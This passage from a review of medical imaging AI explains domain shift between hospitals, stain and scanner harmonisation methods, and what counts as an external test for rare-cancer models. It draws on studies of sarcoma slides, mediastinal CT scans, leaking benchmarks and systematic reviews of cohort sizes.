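Castro and colleagues add a third quantity, Z, for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. This lets them separate changes in the body from changes in how a machine records it.

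| Type of shift | What differs between hospitals | In symbols | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common each diagnosis is | P(Y) | Reweight the model if the new proportions are known |
| Manifestation | How the disease appears in the body, for example because more patients have advanced tumours | P(Z∣Y) | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | How the scanner or laboratory records the same anatomy | P(X∣Z) | Standardise the images or make the model less sensitive to them |
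| Annotation | Which label experts give the same image | P(Y∣X) | Relabel some or all of the cases |

A change in subtype mix can fall into either of the first two rows, depending on whether the dataset records subtypes. If it does, a hospital with a higher proportion of patients with subtype B has a prevalence shift, which the team can correct for with the kind of arithmetic used above. If the dataset records only "cancer", the disease seems to look different at that hospital, and the team has no subtype proportions to reweight. Recording subtypes is therefore worthwhile even when each group is too small to assess separately.

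Teams sometimes check for domain shift by comparing images from two hospitals. This can miss an annotation shift, because the distribution of images, P(X), stays the same when two groups of experts label the same images differently.

Models that outline tumours are a special case, because experts draw the outline from the image itself. Castro and colleagues argue that a change in the patients alone does not alter the relation between image and outline, so the model should in theory work on new patients without adjustment. This holds only if the training cases covered the kinds of patient the model will be used on, which is unlikely for a small cohort of a varied disease.

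### A test on sarcomas and their mimics

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, examined several of these differences in one group of rare tumours. They trained models to sort slides into 14 diagnoses. These were sarcomas, such as Ewing sarcoma and synovial sarcoma, and tumours that resemble them, including lymphoma and benign growths such as nodular fasciitis. At least three specialist pathologists reviewed each case using molecular tests, so all the labels followed one standard.

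The researchers compared six foundation models with ResNet50, a conventional network that had no pretraining on pathology slides. They used the foundation models to extract features from each slide, then trained a small classifier on them. Two of the models, TITAN and PRISM, summarise a whole slide at once. The other four process tiles separately, and the classifier combines the tiles' features.

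The slides came from four collections, all assembled at the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital (RNOH) in London, a referral centre for these tumours.

| Collection | Images | Staining | Scanners | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 patients per diagnosis | 1,394 | RNOH | One | 835 for training, 279 for tuning, 280 for testing |
| Neighbouring sections from 14 tumours, one per diagnosis | 1,243 | 30 other hospitals | Three | Comparing colours and model features |
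| Eight patients per diagnosis | 335 | RNOH | Three | Testing scanner changes and very small training sets |
| Other patients from the RNOH archive | 934 | 74 hospitals, including RNOH | One | 813 for testing, 121 for extra training |

The next table shows the accuracy of models trained only on RNOH slides, averaged over the 14 diagnoses with equal weight for each. The last column shows whether adding the other 121 slides to the training set significantly improved accuracy on the 813 varied slides.

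| Model | Accuracy, RNOH test slides | Accuracy, slides stained in 74 hospitals | Significant gain from 121 varied slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Path Foundation | 0.91 | 0.74 | Yes |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 0.91 | 0.74 | Yes |
| UNI-v2 | 0.94 | 0.84 | Yes |
| PRISM | 0.88 | 0.81 | No |
| Virchow | 0.92 | 0.86 | No |
| TITAN | 0.93 | 0.87 | No |

Every model did significantly worse on the varied slides. The conventional network lost over 40% of its accuracy, while TITAN and Virchow lost about six percentage points. UNI-v2 scored highest on the RNOH slides but third on the others, so choosing a model by its results at the home hospital would have missed the best one for slides from elsewhere.

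Accuracy differed greatly between diagnoses, which the average does not show. The models remained accurate on synovial sarcoma, desmoid fibromatosis and dermatofibrosarcoma protuberans, a skin tumour, but did worst on nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma, both benign. The RNOH test set had about 20 slides per diagnosis, so each slide accounted for about five percentage points of a diagnosis's accuracy.

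Adding the 121 varied slides helped the weaker models most and improved results for nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma. Accuracy on the RNOH slides fell slightly for three of the foundation models. TITAN, Virchow and PRISM showed no significant gain, but this does not rule out a small one. Chai and colleagues used a test that treats the answers before and after the addition as coming from separate groups of slides, although both came from the same 813, and this makes a small gain harder to detect. The 121 slides added new patients as well as new stains, and they came from the same archive as the test slides, so a hospital that sends no slides to RNOH might see a smaller benefit.

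Staining probably explains much of the loss, but the design cannot show how much. All the slides in the accuracy table went through the same type of scanner and had the same standard of diagnosis, which rules out those two causes. But the patients differed, and the outside cases may have been harder because hospitals often send slides to a referral centre for a second opinion. Since all the outside cases reached one centre, the test covered staining from 74 laboratories but not the usual range of patients at the hospitals that sent them.

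The sections from 14 tumours avoid this problem. RNOH cut each tumour's sections from a single block of tissue, sent them to 30 hospitals for routine staining, and scanned each returned slide on three machines. The colours grouped mainly by scanner, not by laboratory. Within each diagnosis, UNI-v2's features formed three clusters, one for each scanner. TITAN's features showed little grouping by scanner, and neither model's features grouped by laboratory. Because the collection had only one patient per diagnosis, it could not show how often the models would be right about new patients.

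To measure the effect of scanners on accuracy, the researchers trained each model on the same slides scanned by each of the three machines in turn, then tested it on RNOH slides from the Aperio scanner. Accuracy was generally highest when the training images also came from the Aperio. CONCH, Virchow, PRISM and ResNet50 were noticeably less accurate when trained on images from the other scanners, while TITAN and UNI-v2 were fairly stable. Chai and colleagues conclude that scanners are a dominant cause of lost performance, but staining or differences between patients must also matter a great deal, because the large losses in the accuracy table occurred without any change of scanner.

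The researchers also used this collection to test how few cases a foundation model may need, training classifiers on one, two, four, six or eight slides per diagnosis. With one slide per diagnosis, TITAN was already more than 75% accurate, while the other models were less accurate. With eight per diagnosis, or 112 slides in all, most of the foundation models exceeded 80%. This is encouraging for rare tumours, but the training and test slides were all stained at RNOH, so the experiment does not show how well a classifier trained on eight slides per diagnosis would work on slides stained at another laboratory.

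### Making images more alike

The most direct way to handle differences in colour is stain normalisation, in which software recolours every slide to match a reference slide before the model processes it. *Staining normalization in histopathology* (Khan, Härkönen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on sections of the same skin, kidney and colon samples, stained by 66 laboratories in 11 countries and digitised on one scanner. Histogram matching, which adjusts the overall distribution of colours, generally came closest to the reference. It may have had an advantage because all the sections contained nearly the same tissue.

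None of the eight stain-normalisation methods improved every poorly stained slide, and some damaged the images. The Vahadane method removed the blue of the haematoxylin, the Macenko method turned red blood cells blue, and a generative network coloured some muscle-cell nuclei red. Software that counts nuclei gave different totals depending on the method, and all eight substantially changed the features that a foundation model extracted.

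A more basic objection to normalising colour is that colour can be a sign of disease. Malignant tissue often takes up more haematoxylin because its nuclei are denser. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, trained a simple model on 37 colour statistics, with no information about shape or structure, and it separated oral cancer from normal tissue with an AUC of 0.73. Making every slide the same colour removes some of that signal. In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025), normalisation made the models' features depend less on the individual slide, as intended, but also, to a smaller degree, less on the disease.

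Stain augmentation randomly alters the colours of each training image, so the model learns to rely on them less. Hua and Zhou compared it with three normalisation methods on images from one archive that they had recoloured to imitate five hospitals. Augmentation gave an AUC of 0.89, and the normalisation methods gave 0.88, 0.87 and 0.83. However, they recoloured the images with the same kind of colour change that the augmentation uses, which probably favoured it. Augmentation also helped on images from real hospitals. In *Mapping cell-to-tissue graphs across human placenta histology whole slide images*, a model that classifies placental cells had an AUC of 0.97 at the institute that supplied its training data. At other institutes, its AUC was 0.69 without augmentation and 0.84 with it.

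Normalisation does better in some studies. In *Pyramid-level training with stain normalization for breast cancer lymph-node metastasis segmentation*, the Vahadane method, the worst of the three methods in Hua and Zhou's study, raised the Dice score on a tuning set from 0.885 to 0.903, while augmentation alone lowered it slightly. In *NucFuseRank* (2026), which covers outlining cell nuclei, normalisation helped on three datasets, hurt on four and made little difference on three. A team therefore has to test the choice on its own task, and with a rare tumour it may have too few cases to detect a difference of one or two points.

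Developers can also train a model to depend less on the scanner. Carloni and colleagues used 54 specimens, each scanned on several machines, and added a penalty that pulled together the features of the same specimen from different scanners and pushed apart those of different specimens from the same scanner. On 224 other specimens, this cut the variation between scanners by 8% to 69%, depending on the foundation model, and slightly raised the AUC for all five models. Using similar scanners from one manufacturer helped little. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) made ten foundation models less sensitive to scanners and stains without reducing their performance on other tasks. Carloni and colleagues' penalty needs only matched scans and no diagnoses, so a team studying a rare tumour could perhaps use slides of common diseases for this step.

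Correcting colour does not remove every difference in how images are acquired. Hua and Zhou also tested their models on 150 patients from other institutions, whose slides had a higher magnification. The AUC of a standard model fell from 0.95 on data like its training set to 0.58, and that of the version designed to withstand colour changes fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. They attribute the failure mainly to magnification, which made the tissue appear about twice as large as in the training images.

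In radiology, the most common correction for measured features is ComBat, a statistical method. For each feature, it assumes that

measured value = overall average + effect of patient characteristics + hospital shift + hospital scale × random variation

or, in the notation of *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025), y = α + xβ + γ + δε. The software estimates γ and δ for each hospital, then subtracts the shift and rescales the random variation. Researchers have used it successfully on many kinds of measurement, including radiomic features, according to *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025).

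ComBat can remove signs of disease if hospitals have different mixes of diagnoses. Suppose a referral centre contributes 40 patients with GIST, whose average value for some texture feature is 10, and a general hospital contributes 40 with benign masses, whose average is 6. Nothing in the data shows whether the scanners or the tumours cause the difference of 4. If ComBat attributes it to the hospitals and removes it, the feature becomes useless for diagnosis. A team can tell ComBat to preserve differences linked to the diagnosis, but this fails here because hospital and diagnosis coincide exactly. It also requires knowing each patient's diagnosis, which the model is supposed to predict for new patients.

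Harmonisation can reduce differences between centres while preserving diagnostic information. *Category-ComBat with distribution coefficient* describes a ComBat variant that reduced these differences in CT features of lung nodules. The harmonised features distinguished benign from malignant nodules at least as well as the original features. For MRI, *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) presents a model that redraws a scan as if it came from another machine. The model preserved brain tumours in scans from patient groups that were not used in training.

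Studies of rare diseases often have too few patients at each site for ComBat. Earlier work recommended 20 to 30 patients per site with a balanced mix of characteristics, as *Multi-scale radiomics in pelvic MRI for endometriosis subtyping* (2026) notes, and more recent studies suggest that 16 to 32 may be enough if another site with many patients serves as the reference. A team that collected 60 patients with a rare tumour from 12 hospitals would have an average of five per hospital.

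## What makes a test external

After correcting its images for differences in scanners and stains, a team still has to find out whether its model works at another hospital. Researchers broadly agree that this takes an external test, but they disagree about what counts as one. *External testing*, part of a scoring guide for radiomics studies, accepts only data from an institution that had no part in developing the model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) also accepts later patients from the same hospital. The definition can change how many models in a field count as externally tested. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* reviews seven models for patients with an infection linked to dialysis, of which one had an external test under the reviewers' strict definition and three under a looser one.

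In the strict sense, an external test measures a finished model's performance on patients from sources its developers did not use. This definition suits rare diseases better than a looser one that accepts later patients from the same hospital. Those patients share the hospital's scanners, laboratory and referral pattern with the training cases, and a model trained on few patients can easily come to depend on these.

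### What each design can show

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence about other hospitals to the strongest.

| Design | What a good score shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | The model has learned more than its training cases | Other hospitals, and the luck of one split |
| Cross-validation | The same, with every patient used for testing | Other hospitals, and any gain from choosing settings on the same scores |
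| Nested cross-validation | The whole building procedure works within this collection | Other hospitals |
| Later patients, same hospital | Performance has lasted at that hospital | Other scanners, laboratories and referral patterns |
| Leave-one-site-out testing | The procedure can produce models that work at an unseen hospital | The final model, and hospitals unlike those in the collection |
| New hospital | The finished model works there | Other hospitals and later years |
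| New country | The finished model copes with another health system | Other countries, and use in daily care |
| Prospective evaluation | The model works on patients as they arrive | Other hospitals and later changes |

Random splits and both forms of cross-validation draw their test patients from the collection the team already has. Kleppe, Skrede and colleagues call this internal validation in *Designing deep learning studies in cancer diagnostics*. It can show that a model has memorised its training cases, but not that it relies on a quirk of the whole collection, such as the two scanners in the earlier example.

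Dividing one hospital's existing dataset by date is barely stronger. *External testing* describes a hypothetical study of 650 patients from one hospital that uses those from 2017–2020 for development and labels those from 2021 "external validation". The paper does not count this as an external test. Kleppe and colleagues call a test on later patients "narrow validation", but only if the team collected and processed the later group separately.

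Testing over time can reveal problems that a test at a new hospital may miss. Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while the model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so a team that looked only at the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

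Leave-one-site-out testing is close to an external test, but it evaluates a training procedure rather than a finished model. With five hospitals of 40 patients each, the team trains five models on 160 patients and tests each at the hospital it left out. It then usually trains a sixth model on all 200 patients and releases that one, which leaves none of the five hospitals to test it on. If the team also compared several network designs and kept the one with the best average over the five rounds, every hospital influenced the choice.

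A hospital in another country is not always a harder test than a new hospital in the same country. A cancer centre abroad may use the same type of scanner and see similar referred patients, while a general hospital across town may differ in both.

In a prospective evaluation, the team fixes its plan and then runs the model on new patients before anyone knows their diagnoses. The team can record the output without showing it to doctors, or let doctors use it and study what they do with it. Studying doctors' use can reveal effects that testing the model alone cannot. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomised doctors to diagnose written cases using either an internet search alone or a search and the model. Accuracy was 28% without the model and 49% with it. But when doctors got a case wrong, they were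 highly confident 66% of the time with the model and 27% without it. Because the trial used written cases, it did not test the model in routine care.

### A pooled dataset split at random

If a team pools data from 900 patients at three hospitals and randomly sets aside 180 patients for testing, the dataset is multicentre but the test is internal, because every test patient comes from a hospital that also supplied training patients. *External testing* also rejects this design.

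The objection matters in practice because networks can recognise which hospital a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* describes an experiment on 8,579 tissue slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs identified the contributing institution with 70% accuracy, and features from a network trained to classify cancers on TCGA slides did so with more than 86% accuracy. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, proposed preserved-site cross-validation, which keeps all of a hospital's patients on the same side of each split.

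Recognising the hospital helps a model when diagnoses are unevenly spread between hospitals, as they usually are when a dataset combines referral centres with general hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays from several sites, with an AUC of 0.78 on a random split. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52, close to guessing, when they also matched the patients on factors such as scanner model and the urgency of the order.

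### A new scanner in the same hospital

A hospital that buys a new scanner can test an existing model on it. Kleppe and colleagues call a test on unfamiliar equipment "domain validation", but they want the test patients to be new as well. Rescanning old slides shows whether the model gives consistent answers on the two machines. Testing new patients on the new scanner also gives some evidence of the model's accuracy. Neither test is strictly external, because the same doctors refer the patients and the same pathologists supply the diagnoses.

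The test is still worth doing, because a model can fail when only the scanner changes, as the mitosis detectors described earlier did, and a hospital can find that out on its own. A report is more informative if it lists what changed between development and testing (the patients, the equipment, the laboratory, the experts who supplied the labels) than if it only calls the test "external".

### Test sets the model may already have seen

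Public image collections make external tests easy, but they often overlap. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, compared three widely used collections of brain tumour MRI images. They found that 83% of the images in the second-largest collection were also in the largest, whose creator had used the second-largest as a source. A team that trains on the largest and tests on the second-largest is therefore mostly testing on its own training images. Only 559 of the second-largest collection's 3,264 images were usable for an external test.

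The largest collection's split was also faulty, because nearly 29% of its test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Surprisingly, nine networks scored 0.009 higher on average after the near-duplicates were removed. The near-duplicates may have been no easier than the other images, or the networks may not have trained long enough to memorise them.

The scores were stable, but a high score on this collection is weak evidence that a network recognises tumours. The images without tumours came from a different source from most of those with tumours, and Vangala and colleagues could tell the two groups apart with a simple model that used only file size, image dimensions and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.959, compared with 0.989 for the best network. The networks never received the file details, but the pixels may carry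 traces of the same processing.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, found similar overlaps in benchmarks for models that answer written questions about tissue slides. All the patients in one popular test set also appeared in a training collection that other teams use. The test set's creators excluded those patients from their own training set, but their training set still included every hospital in the test set. Another benchmark's own training set contained 83% of its test patients.

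Zhang and colleagues also found that one model was 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate on patients it had seen in training than on patients it had not. The direction is plausible, but the size is uncertain. In the largest comparison, the model answered 65.9% of 325 items correctly for seen patients and 62.1% of 58 items for unseen ones, a gap with a 95% interval of about −10 to +17 points. The four comparisons also overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

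Foundation models make it harder to tell whether a test is external, because developers often do not publish a full list of the images used for pretraining. A hospital team may train only a small classifier on top of a foundation model, using its own cases, and test it on a public set without knowing that the foundation model was pretrained on the same slides. Pretraining often uses no diagnoses, so this overlap probably inflates the results less than training on the labelled cases would, but the team cannot measure the effect.

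Chen and colleagues built their language model on one pretrained on large public text collections. They say they cannot rule out that this text included their public benchmarks, and they also tested the model on unpublished records from four hospitals, where its accuracy ranged from 48% to 84%. Records that are unpublished or date from after pretraining offer the best protection against such contamination. Without them, a team can call a public test external only if it can show that the test was not in the pretraining data.

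### Mediastinal tumours from 136 hospitals

*A clinically applicable and generalizable deep learning model for anterior mediastinal tumors* (Takemura, Miyake and colleagues, 2026) is difficult to classify. Anterior mediastinal tumours grow in the space in front of the heart and windpipe. The most common types in the study were thymoma and thymic carcinoma, rare tumours of the thymus gland. The researchers collected one CT scan for each of 711 patients. The scans came from 136 hospitals, but all the patients were diagnosed at the National Cancer Center Hospital in Tokyo between 2000 and 2024.

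The team trained a segmentation network on 485 scans from 15 hospitals and used another 62 scans from those hospitals to choose the best version. It set aside 164 scans from 121 other hospitals for testing. A surgeon or a radiology technologist outlined each tumour, and two experienced radiologists checked the outlines. The network marks the tumour but does not classify its type.

On the test set, the average Dice score was 0.82. The network found 87% of the tumours (95% interval 81% to 92%) and produced 0.61 false positives per scan. A tumour counted as found if the overlap between the network's outline and the experts' was at least half of their combined volume.

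| Group | Scans | Dice score | Sensitivity | False positives per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test scans | 164 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Tumour over 8 cm | 68 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Tumour 5–8 cm | 57 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Tumour under 5 cm | 39 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Thymoma | 74 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Thymic carcinoma | 71 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Thymic cyst | 10 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
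| Lymphoma | 6 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Other types | 3 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Canon scanner | 80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| GE scanner | 37 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Siemens scanner | 35 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Fujifilm scanner | 6 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Philips scanner | 6 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Dice scores by scanner do not fit the overall score of 0.82. Weighted by the number of scans, they average 0.855, whereas the scores by tumour size and by type both average 0.82. If the other four makers' scores are right, Canon's should be about 0.82 instead of 0.89, so the table is poor evidence that the network works better on Canon scanners.

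The design is a strong test of whether the network works on different equipment. The 121 hospitals had machines from five manufacturers, and none had supplied a scan for training or tuning. The mix of tumours also changed. Thymic carcinomas made up 21% of the training set and 43% of the test set, and the network outlined them as well as it did thymomas. But there were 164 test scans, so at least 78 hospitals supplied only one each. The study therefore gives an average across hospitals and cannot show whether the network fails at a particular one.

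The patients were less independent than the scanners, because doctors had noticed their tumours and referred them all to the same cancer centre. The test set therefore lacks patients whose tumours went unnoticed or were treated at local hospitals. Takemura and colleagues acknowledge this possible selection bias. They also excluded incomplete and poor-quality scans, which a hospital using the network would still have to deal with. The same centre supplied all the reference outlines, so the test could not show whether experts elsewhere outline tumours differently.

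One way referral could inflate the result is by leaving out small tumours, since 68 of the 164 tumours were wider than 8 cm. The Dice score of 0.77 for tumours under 5 cm suggests that size alone would not lower performance much. But someone had already noticed those small tumours, and the tumours the network missed completely tended to be small or low in contrast.

The study's test is therefore external with respect to scanners but not patient selection. The same limitation applies to the study by Chai and colleagues, in which 74 hospitals sent slides to the London sarcoma centre.

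Every test scan also contained a lesion, so the false-positive rate applies only to people with lesions. Some of the 0.61 false positives per scan were real tumours that the network had outlined poorly. When the researchers required only 10% overlap, sensitivity rose to 95% and false positives fell to 0.51 per scan, which suggests that about one mark in every two scans was mostly or entirely outside a tumour. In some cases the network had marked the aorta, an error that could also occur in healthy people.

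Takemura and colleagues suggest that the network could help with screening, where the false-alarm rate in people without a tumour is crucial. Suppose one chest CT in 1,000 shows such a tumour, and the network raises false alarms on the other scans at the same rate of 0.51 per scan. It would then raise about 510 false alarms for each tumour present. The true rate could be much lower or higher, and measuring it requires scans of people without the disease.

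Claims about the rarest types have almost no support. The network found five of the six lymphomas, which gives an exact 95% interval for sensitivity of 36% to nearly 100%. The only carcinoid in the test set was counted in a group of three "other" tumours, and the network found all three. The published interval for that group is 100% to 100%, but three successes out of three are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 29%. Takemura and colleagues say they could not reliably assess very rare types such as carcinoid.

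### Fixing the main analysis in advance

A cohort from an entirely separate hospital does not give a reliable result if the team tests on it repeatedly. Kleppe and colleagues argue that researchers should specify one primary analysis before they open the external cohort. Otherwise they can try several models, thresholds or patient groups and emphasise the best result. A team may also see a poor score, fix the apparent cause and test again on the same patients, even though those patients have now been used to tune the model.

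Choosing the best model after seeing the test results can greatly inflate its score when the test set is small. Suppose a team tests ten models, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, on the same 40 tumours. If the models' errors are unrelated, the highest measured sensitivity will be about 89% on average. Models trained on the same data tend to miss the same tumours, which reduces the inflation but rarely removes it. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons do not solve the problem when each new analysis depends on the result of the last.

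Kleppe and colleagues examined 50 influential studies of deep learning in cancer that included an external cohort, and found that all had analysed the cohort in more than one way. Twenty named a primary performance measure, but only eight had specified a primary analysis in advance. A team that names only the measure can still choose the model, the threshold and the patients.

Their proposed protocol, PIECES, covers the following:

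- the date of the protocol and any earlier look at the external cohort that could have revealed how images relate to diagnoses;
- the finished system, including its threshold and exactly how it processes a new patient;
- the origin of the external cohort, the rules for including patients, and the people the cohort represents;
- the primary analysis, with any secondary analyses listed separately.

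Kleppe and colleagues also recommend registering the protocol online, encrypted until publication if necessary, and recording any later change as a postscript. They prefer a primary analysis that uses a threshold set during development, because a threshold chosen on the external cohort would hide a shift in the model's scores. Such details can change the reported performance. In Takemura's results, sensitivity was 95% or 87%, depending on how much overlap counted as a detection.

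Fixing the analysis in advance takes little effort and is especially valuable for rare cancers. A team can replace a spoiled test set with next year's patients if the cancer is common, but may have to wait a decade if it is rare. However, a protocol only makes the result for the chosen cohort more trustworthy. If all the patients came through one referral centre, even a registered analysis would describe only referred patients.

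### One external test or repeated local tests

Van Calster and colleagues object to calling any model "validated", because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time, and a single external test covers only one setting at one time. They also oppose journals' demands for an external test in every paper that presents a new model, since teams may respond by reporting one favourable result. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns against tests on small or convenient samples, and suggests that a model built on a large, representative dataset may not need an immediate external test. Few rare-cancer datasets are large and representative, so this exception will seldom apply.

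Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, propose that each hospital instead test a model on its own past patients, run it on new patients without using the output in their care, adjust it with the data collected, and repeat the test at intervals. Developers sell one model to many hospitals, and researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Local tests can also measure whether the model fits the hospital's way of working, which tests on an outside dataset cannot.

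This argument is strongest for models, such as readmission predictors, that use information about how a hospital operates. Imaging models depend less on such information, although they do depend on the scanner. The silent phase tests the model as it was before adjustment, so the adjusted model needs to be tested on new patients.

Rarity is the greater obstacle. The hospital in the earlier example would need more than nine years to collect enough tumours for a precise estimate of sensitivity. By then it would probably have replaced both the scanner and the model. If each hospital relied on its own cases, none would learn in time whether the model misses tumours.

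A single hospital can, however, measure false alarms quickly. About 292 scans of people without the tumour can estimate a specificity of about 95% to within 2.5 points, and a busy radiology department could collect them in weeks. Repeating the check after each change of scanner or software takes little work, and it fills the gap that Takemura's test set left.

For a rare cancer, the two approaches complement each other. Sensitivity has to be measured in external tests that combine patients from many hospitals, with the analysis fixed in advance because the cases are so hard to replace. Each hospital can then check its own false alarms and whether the model's scores have shifted, both before relying on the model and at regular intervals afterwards. Kleppe and colleagues' sequence of studies also continues past external testing and ends with monitoring in routine use.

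## What published studies report about cohort size and external testing

Most published imaging models for rare cancers have never had an external test, and the external tests usually include few patients. This evidence comes mainly from systematic reviews, in which researchers gather all the studies they can find on a question and record the same details about each.

### Scores on outside data

In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 83 studies that tested neural networks on images from outside sources. Of the 86 models in these studies, 70 (81%) performed worse on the outside images than on images from their own source. The loss was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 models (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). Pozzi and colleagues report a median change in AUC of −0.046.

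If outside data made no difference, about 43 of the 86 models would score lower on it by chance. Seventy did, but the cause can't be determined from that count alone. If luck or leakage inflated a model's internal score, the model would probably also score lower on a second group of patients from the same hospital, with no change of scanner or case mix. The losses therefore reflect both inflated internal scores and domain shift.

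*Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, published by Radiology Business, reports that a review by Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant link between external performance and the size of the development dataset or the number of institutions that supplied it. This is weak evidence that size is unimportant, because the models covered many organs, diseases and kinds of scan, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. Yu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models trained on larger datasets generalised better.

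Several models did better on external data, but the reviewers warn that this does not prove a model generalises. An external set may contain only easy cases, or its images may include clues to the diagnosis, such as text printed on the scan. The largest gain was on a public set of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples.

Other reviews report gaps of similar size. *Artificial Intelligence for Non-Invasive Prediction of Molecular Signatures in Spinal Metastases* (2025) covers 11 studies of tumours that had spread to the spine. The average AUC was 0.85 in internal tests and 0.79 in the five studies with an external test. In *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (2022), pooled sensitivity was 89% internally and 83% externally, while specificity was 83% internally and 85% externally. These comparisons are rougher than the one by Yu and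 colleagues, who compared each model's internal and external results, because the internal and external averages come from different groups of studies.

Changing the decision threshold can sometimes recover part of the accuracy a model loses on new patients. Pozzi and colleagues describe a model that used PET scans to predict where head and neck cancer would return after repeat radiotherapy. Its balanced accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70% on independent patients, then rose to 78% with a new threshold. The model's scores had shifted, and the remaining gap suggests that they also separated the patients less well.

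### Counts for rare tumours

*AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 325 studies published up to July 2024, including 82 on gastrointestinal stromal tumours (GIST). The data came from a single centre in 190 studies (58.5%) and from several centres in 93. Only 70 studies (21.5%) had an external test, and another 41 had no independent test set or did not document one clearly. Just 4% stated the intended sample size and how the team determined it.

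*Quality appraisal of radiomics-based studies on chondrosarcoma using METhodological RadiomICs Score (METRICS)* (Gitto, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) covers 18 studies of chondrosarcoma, a cancer of cartilage, with a median of 103 patients. Only six used data from more than one centre, and five had an external test. All 18 used scans taken before the study began.

Studies of some other cancers have larger cohorts. *Systematic review of artificial intelligence and radiomics for preoperative prediction* (2025) covers 11 studies of models that predict whether cancer of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat, has spread to the lymph nodes or broken out of them. The median study had 279 patients and the smallest had 33. Two studies focused on cancer that had broken out of a lymph node, and neither included an external test.

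The table compares these figures with those from two wider collections of studies. *Radiology artificial intelligence* covers 535 deep learning papers from 2015 to 2019, and Zhong and colleagues collected 116 radiomics studies from leading journals. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Review | Subject | Studies | Median patients | From one centre | Tested externally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaanderman and colleagues | Soft-tissue and bone tumours | 325 | – | 58.5% | 21.5% |
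| Gitto and colleagues | Chondrosarcoma | 18 | 103 | 67% | 28% |
| *Systematic review of artificial intelligence and radiomics for preoperative prediction* | Oropharyngeal cancer | 11 | 279 | 36% | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | Radiomics, leading journals, 2023 | 116 | 223 | – | 51% |
| *Radiology artificial intelligence* | Radiology, 2015–2019 | 535 | 460 | – | 14% |

The share of papers with an external test depends heavily on which papers the reviewers collect. It was 51% in the leading journals but 14% in a much larger set of 1,574 radiomics publications that Pozzi and colleagues cite. Reviewers also define external tests differently, so a difference of a few percentage points between two rows means little.

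External test sets were small even in the 20 externally tested papers that scored highest on Spaanderman and colleagues' quality checklists. They ranged from 30 to 388 patients, with a median of 62. If half of 62 patients had the disease and a model found 28 of those 31, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, with an exact 95% interval of 74% to 98%. The reviewers count 12 papers that used a single outside centre, but their table shows 13.

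One of the 20 papers addresses the earlier example of stomach masses. Its model separates GIST from leiomyoma, a benign muscle tumour, on ultrasound images taken from inside the stomach. The AUC was 0.95 for 241 patients at an outside centre and 0.87 for 59 patients the team followed prospectively. The interval around 0.87 runs from 0.78 to 0.98, so the difference could be due to chance.

Another paper describes a model that predicts which patients with soft-tissue sarcoma will have no living tumour left after pre-surgical treatment. In the external test of 53 patients, its accuracy was 86% even though its sensitivity was only 20%.

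### Quality scores

Reviewers often grade studies against a checklist as well as counting patients and centres. Spaanderman and colleagues found that studies scored an average of 28.9 on a 53-item version of CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging. The studies averaged 5.1 out of 30 on FUTURE-AI, a newer guideline on whether medical AI is trustworthy and ready for use.

The chondrosarcoma studies scored between 37% and 95% on METRICS, a scoring system for radiomics, but only between 3% and 44% on the older Radiomics Quality Score. One reason is that seven of the older score's 36 points are only for prospective studies registered in a trial database. Teams working on a tumour with few new cases a year can seldom earn those points, which is why Gitto and colleagues prefer METRICS. Gitto led four of the 18 studies and was one of the three scorers, though the other two gave those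 four papers similar scores.

In *Radiomics from Routine CT and PET/CT Imaging in Laryngeal Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (2026), which covers 20 studies, the reviewers gave no points for anything a paper left unreported, so a low score may reflect a poor study or incomplete reporting.

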